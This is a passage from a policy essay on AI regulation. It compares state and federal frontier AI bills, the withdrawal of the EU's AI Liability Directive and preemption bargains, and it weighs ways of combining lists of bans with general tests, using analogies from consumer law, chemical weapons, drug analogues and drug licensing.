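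The two-year delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it also gave opponents time to argue for a weaker law. During that time the law produced no cases, and supporters could not point to anyone it had helped. A sponsor who needs to offer a delay could have part of the law take effect immediately, such as a duty to keep records of automated decisions.

Texas went further in the same direction. A bill filed in December 2024 resembled Colorado's, with a duty of reasonable care for high-risk systems. In March 2025 its sponsor replaced it with HB 149, which became law that June and took effect in January 2026. HB 149 dropped the duty of care for private companies and instead forbids a short list of practices, including developing or using AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.

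These are category bans in form, but they are harder to enforce than the test they replaced. Under Colorado's original act, if the hiring software accepted 60% of men and 45% of women, the attorney general would have asked whether the employer took reasonable care to find and fix the gap. In Texas, the attorney general has to prove that the company meant to discriminate, and under the act a disparate impact is not enough to prove this. An employer that never checked its software is therefore in a better position than one that checked, found the gap and left it alone, because the second employer's records might suggest intent.

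Requiring intent spares companies that make honest mistakes with software they don't fully understand, which is a reasonable aim when the penalty is severe. But it is a poor fit for hiring software, where the most common problem is likely to be unintended bias. Texas also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation, which the business groups in California had asked for and failed to get.

When "a few clear bans" replace a harm test, legislators should check what each ban requires someone to prove. The EU's ban on scraping facial images requires no proof of intent or harm, but a ban that requires proof of intent can easily cover less than the harm test it replaced.

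### The EU's abandoned liability directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm done by AI. Companies would still have been liable only if they were at fault. But the directive would have let courts, in some cases, order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's proven fault caused what its AI system did, unless the company showed otherwise. Those two changes could have decided a lawsuit by a rejected job applicant who could not see how the software worked.

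The proposed AI Liability Directive was already a compromise, since it kept the need to prove fault, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it foresaw no agreement. Opponents argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough, though the Product Liability Directive would not help a rejected applicant.

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

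Companies that operate nationwide usually prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, and they may accept duties in return for one. Preemption of state laws is therefore the most valuable concession that supporters of a federal AI law can offer, but also the most dangerous, because it can remove protections that other people have already won.

The state bargains have also included limits on local rules. SB 53 stops California's cities from making their own rules for frontier models, and SB 315 does the same in Illinois. Advocates gave up little there, as few city councils were planning to regulate the training of frontier models. Texas's HB 149, which began as a protection against discrimination, overrides local rules on the use of AI in general, and this might undo Austin's ban on face recognition by its own employees.

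All three states also let developers meet some of their duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. Illinois allows this only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, a condition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes is missing elsewhere. The condition protects the audits from a weak federal standard that exists alongside state law, but not if Congress overrides the state law altogether. President Trump has already told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

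By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals, none of which was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would ask of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
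- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic had circulated a different draft in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

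The requirement of imminence may matter even more than the preemption. Most evidence about a new model comes from tests of what it can do. These may show that it could help a novice make a pathogen, but they will rarely show that a particular person is about to try. A government that had to prove an imminent risk might therefore be unable to win in court until it was too late to prevent the harm. Under Schiff's approach, the developer would need approval first, so delay or doubt would keep the model unreleased. The argument for going to court is that officials can be wrong or politically motivated, and mistakenly blocking a useful model could do great harm to patients and businesses. A middle course would let the regulator stop a release for perhaps 60 days based on test results, and require a court's approval for anything longer.

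Whether advocates should trade away state laws depends on what those laws would do if they were kept. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so overriding them now would give them up before anyone has seen whether they work. But a federal power to block a model would be worth more than any of the three states' disclosure duties if the government could use it. Advocates could ask Congress to override state laws only where an equivalent federal duty is in force, so that a delay in the federal duty would not leave a gap.

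### How the price compares with that of bans

The EU's bans kept their heavy fines through years of negotiation over what they should cover. A company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million for breaching one. Under any of the three state frontier laws, the same company risks $1 million for a first violation. One likely reason is that opponents of a ban can ask for an exception for their own use, as police forces did, and then have less reason to care about the penalty. A general duty to prevent harm leaves no room for such exceptions, so the companies it covers bargain over the consequences of breaching it.

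New York's and Illinois's frontier laws both state that they do not give private people a right to sue. Companies' experience with Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue without having suffered harm, gives them a strong reason to resist similar laws. Advocates who cannot win a right to sue still gain some benefit from published plans, because a victim in a negligence case could use a developer's failure to follow its own plan as evidence.

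Advocates of harm-based rules have had to wait for them to take effect. The EU's first bans applied six months after the AI Act entered into force, while the high-risk duties have slipped to December 2027 and later. Illinois's audits start eighteen months after the governor signed them into law, and Colorado's duty of care did not start on its original date. Harm-based duties take longer to prepare for because a company has to test systems and write procedures, whereas it can comply with a ban by stopping the banned practice. But each extra year gives opponents another legislative session in which to fight the rules.

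Many of the American bans on face recognition are city laws, so a state or Congress can preempt them without the city's consent. The frontier laws are state laws, which only the federal government can preempt. Campaigners who won a city ban may therefore lose it in negotiations over a harm-based law that they took no part in. They would benefit from asking for an explicit exemption for existing local bans whenever a state or federal AI bill appears.

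## How to combine a list of bans with a general test

Legislators in other fields have often combined a list of bans with a general test, because a list can miss new abuses and a test can be slow and uncertain even against familiar ones. Consumer law, arms control, drug law and medicines law each combine them differently, and each approach has a track record of at least ten years.

The AI Act bans untargeted scraping of faces but not voices, so its list of bans would not stop a company from collecting recordings across the internet and building a database that identifies speakers. Data protection law might stop the company.

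### A list backed by a general clause

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) gives authorities three ways to act against a trader:

- An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The authority only has to show that the trader did one of them, such as displaying a trust mark without authorisation.
- Rules on misleading and aggressive practices also require it to show that the average consumer would probably have decided differently.
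- A general clause covers anything else that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions materially.

An authority can order a trader to stop a practice, or not to begin an imminent one, without proving loss, intention or negligence. It can also demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as false if the trader doesn't provide it. So even the general clause requires less proof than the FTC's unfairness test, under which the agency must show substantial injury.

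The combination has lasted two decades, with mixed results. The European Commission (2013) thought that the general rules worked as a "catch all" and that the list was effective against common tricks such as fake free offers. Its *Fitness Check of EU consumer law on digital fairness* (2024) rated the effectiveness of EU consumer law online as "limited". Designers could not turn the general principles into decisions about software, and anyone testing the principles in court faced a difficult burden of proof. The Commission estimated that consumers lost at least €7.9 billion a year from problems online, compared with compliance costs of €511 million to €737 million. These figures don't show whether the rules are worth having, because the losses occurred despite the rules.

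The list has also grown slowly, because only new legislation can change it. It began with 31 practices and had reached 35 by EU Monitor's count. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) added several more, including displaying uncertified sustainability labels. According to Mondaq's *Recent publication of Directive 2024/825 on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2024), these additions became binding on 27 September 2026, two and a half years after the directive's publication.

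In November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The act would ban manipulative interfaces in general, list some that are always unlawful, and let the Commission extend the part of the list that covers such interfaces by delegated act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) expects a legal dispute over this power, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and a ban may be one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power and want it to cover the whole list, including offline practices. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), trade associations had already objected to the plans in March, warning of additional layers of regulation.

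The directive already covers some AI. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Expert Opinion on the Future of Consumer Protection in the EU* notes that systems banned by the AI Act's first two prohibitions may also be unfair commercial practices if they aim to influence what people buy. A general clause in the AI Act would go beyond shopping. It might forbid supplying or using an AI system without reasonable care where significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights is likely. Such a clause could have covered nudification apps without an amendment. It would be weaker against the voice database, because the authority would have to show that being identifiable is a significant harm.

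The main drawback of adding a general clause to a list of bans is that companies would be less certain what the law prohibits. A company would have good reason to object to a fine of 7% of its turnover under a clause that no court had interpreted. Legislators could let authorities order a company to stop a practice under the general clause, and reserve the largest fines for listed practices and for companies that disobey an order. Businesses would probably still oppose the clause, but they would have less to fear from an honest mistake.

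### A ban defined by purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons, according to the text reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose. In the extract published by ASSET, it covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Those purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and policing, and the exception applies only if the types and quantities of chemicals fit them.

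Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a water company may keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts it in a bomb has made a chemical weapon. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's three schedules of listed chemicals. Schedule 1 covers chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons that have little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, so a chemical can be unlisted and still be illegal as a weapon.

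This mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that was not then on any schedule. The ban already covered it, and the Convention's members added agents of this type to Schedule 1 in 2019. Good drafting has not ensured compliance, however. Investigators from the OPCW, the body that oversees the Convention, concluded that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018, after Syria had joined the treaty in 2013.

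An AI rule on this model would forbid anyone to collect people's biometric data without consent in order to identify them, except for listed purposes and on a scale that fits those purposes. The voice database would be illegal even though the rule didn't mention voices. The condition about types and quantities is especially worth copying, because intentions are hard to prove and quantities can be evidence that a stated purpose is false. A laboratory studying accents might need a few thousand anonymous speakers. If it holds 50 million named recordings and has given the police a login, an authority would have grounds to reject that explanation. The same condition would help with the AI Act's exemption for testing, since a developer would struggle to explain why a test needed 100,000 outside users.

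The main drawback of a purpose test is that compliance is hard to check. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that toxic chemicals have many legitimate uses, which leaves member states to police what people do with them. Databases are harder to inspect than tanks of chlorine, because a company can copy them in minutes and keep them anywhere. A purpose test also works poorly for general-purpose models, which is why the EU's nudification ban requires safeguards as well.

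Researchers and companies whose harmless uses are missing from the permitted list would object to having to ask legislators to add them. Police would want an exception, and they have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

### A list extended by similarity

Drug makers can get around a list of banned substances by slightly altering a molecule. Congress responded in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which treats a substance as a banned drug if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in the two strictest categories and its effect, real or claimed by the seller, is substantially similar or stronger. The law applies only to substances meant for human consumption, so sellers printed "not for human consumption" on the packets.

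American courts have found the word "similar" hard to apply. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado held the law too vague to apply to a drug whose resemblance to a banned one chemists disputed. Other courts have mostly upheld it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. That protects people who could not have known, but it makes prosecution harder.

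The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 does not require similarity at all. It bans the supply, for human consumption, of anything capable of producing a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for substances such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The older list of controlled drugs remains, with heavier penalties. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that:

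- open sale had largely ended, with 332 retailers stopping;
- use fell considerably among adults, did not change significantly among under-16s, and continued or rose in prisons;
- street dealers became the main source;
- new substances kept appearing;
- there had been about 270 prosecutions and 170 sentences.

The Home Office concluded that the Act had met most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the campaign group Transform called the same findings evidence of "extensive failure" because dealers had taken over the trade and the "cat and mouse" game had continued. The two disagree mainly about which aims matter most. Neither could compare the results with a part of the country that had no ban.

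During the early prosecutions, the Home Office's own expert told a court that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was exempt as a medical product, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office will continue to pursue 'hippy crack' cases*. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the Act covered it. The review found no evidence that the Act had harmed trade in exempt substances, so its exemptions seem to have caused more trouble than its breadth.

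The Home Office suggested that chemists may still develop new substances because the penalties for listed drugs are heavier. This is a reason to be cautious about reserving the largest AI fines for listed practices, since companies would still profit from staying off the list. Legislators could reduce this incentive by raising the fine under the general clause once courts or regulators have clarified the clause.

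An AI ban could cover any practice "substantially similar in its effect on people" to a listed one. The voice database would be an easy case. Harder cases would require comparing risks. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission must already do this before it adds a use to the AI Act's high-risk list. Similarity of technique would be a poor test, because software has no equivalent of a molecule's structure and two very different programs can do the same thing. The regulator could publish each finding of similarity and penalise only what companies do afterwards, so that they have fair warning. Defence lawyers would oppose a version with criminal penalties, and so might some civil liberties groups that support bans, because vague offences give police more discretion.

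The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains a narrower version of the general test. According to Sibony and colleagues' summary, it would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with its chapter on digital fairness. A similar clause in the AI Act could apply to police who delay a search by an hour to avoid the ban on live identification. It would not apply to the voice database, because there is no ban for its owner to evade.

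### A ban that proof can lift

Since 1962, American companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar burden of proof for AI developers. High-risk systems would be unlawful by default, and a developer would have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes and legal basis were legitimate.

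The AI Act partly follows this approach, but most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Under a licence, an authority would make that assessment and keep the system off the market if doubts remained. The owner of the voice database would need to justify it before collecting any data, and would probably fail.

Licensing needs a lot of staff. If an authority received 500 applications a year and spent 40 working days on each, it would need about 91 reviewers working 220 days a year. With 30 reviewers, it would finish 165 applications a year and the backlog would grow by 335. AI companies also change their products far more often than drug companies change a pill, so the law would have to define which updates need new approval. Small companies would have the most reason to object, since large ones can more easily withstand delays.

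The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the consumer group BEUC, asks legislators to make companies prove that they comply with consumer law once consumers signal possible misconduct. This would reduce the work of the authority, which would deal only with disputed cases, but the rule would not help people who never find out that software affected them.

Reversing the burden of proof would not satisfy people such as Selinger and Hartzog, who object to face recognition however accurate it is. If legislators agree with them, they should ban the practice outright instead of inviting companies to prove how well it works.

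### Three cases under each design

If a legislature kept the EU's list of bans and added one of the four designs as sketched above, three invented cases would probably turn out as follows.

| Case | General clause | Purpose test | Similarity | Proof first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop tracks customers by their walk, without using faces | Lawful unless an authority shows likely harm | Unlawful if the shop identifies people without consent | Probably lawful, since the ban on live identification binds only police | Unlawful until approved |
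| An app infers sadness from messages and shows gambling adverts | Unlawful if an authority shows likely losses and a lack of care | Not covered, since the app identifies nobody | Probably unlawful, since it resembles the ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Unlawful until approved |
| A charity scrapes voice recordings to find kidnapped children | Lawful if the charity is careful | Lawful if finding victims is a permitted purpose | Probably unlawful, since the scraping ban has no exceptions | Lawful after a delay |

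Only the proof-first design would stop the shop and the app but allow the charity, assuming that the authority judges well and the charity can wait. A less burdensome option is to use a purpose test for identifying people, where the objection is mainly to surveillance, and a general clause for the gambling app, where people lose money.

### Principles first, detail later

Legislators can also change the mixture over time. For frontier models, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow these principles, and that regulators' expertise be built up urgently. The requirements would probably become more specific as good practice became clearer. A rule might, for example, require developers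 to run a particular test in a particular way.

This approach rests on seven assumptions, including that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Its proponents accept that anyone who disputes the assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

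The frontier laws in California and New York partly follow this approach, because developers write their own safety plans, but neither law requires an independent audit. Without close oversight, developers decide for themselves what a principle means, which is a serious problem if their incentives are as Schuett and colleagues assume.

EU consumer law gives a reason to doubt that regulators will make a general test more specific unless the law requires it. Nineteen years after the directive, the Commission reported that the directive's principles were still too general for online design. An AI law could set a date, perhaps three years after it takes effect, by which the regulator must publish specific requirements or explain why it is too early to do so. Companies would object that the requirements could change after they had built their systems, so the law should also give them time to adapt.

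### Expiry dates

UK ministers can also use a temporary class drug order to control a new substance for up to a year while expert advisers assess its harm. An AI law could similarly let a regulator ban a new practice for 18 months, after which the ban would end unless the legislature made it permanent. With such a power, the European Commission could have acted against nudification apps within weeks of the outcry, without waiting for a suitable bill. This might also ease the dispute about essential elements, since elected legislators would make the lasting decision, but a court could still object to the temporary ban.

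An expiry date forces a decision only if somebody wants to avoid the consequences of doing nothing. The Commission's powers to amend parts of the AI Act run for five years from August 2024, then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so that date may pass without debate. By contrast, when Virginia's rules on police face recognition expired, the old ban returned. Legislators should require a public report on the evidence at least six months before the deadline.

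Supporters of a ban may object that they will have to win the same argument again when it expires, and a company might wait for it to end. Companies that stop a lawful business for 18 months could also lose customers for good, even if legislators later decide the practice was harmless. Expiry dates are therefore most useful for emergency bans and for numbers that go out of date, such as accuracy scores and computing thresholds. They are less suitable for bans based on dignity or freedom from surveillance.
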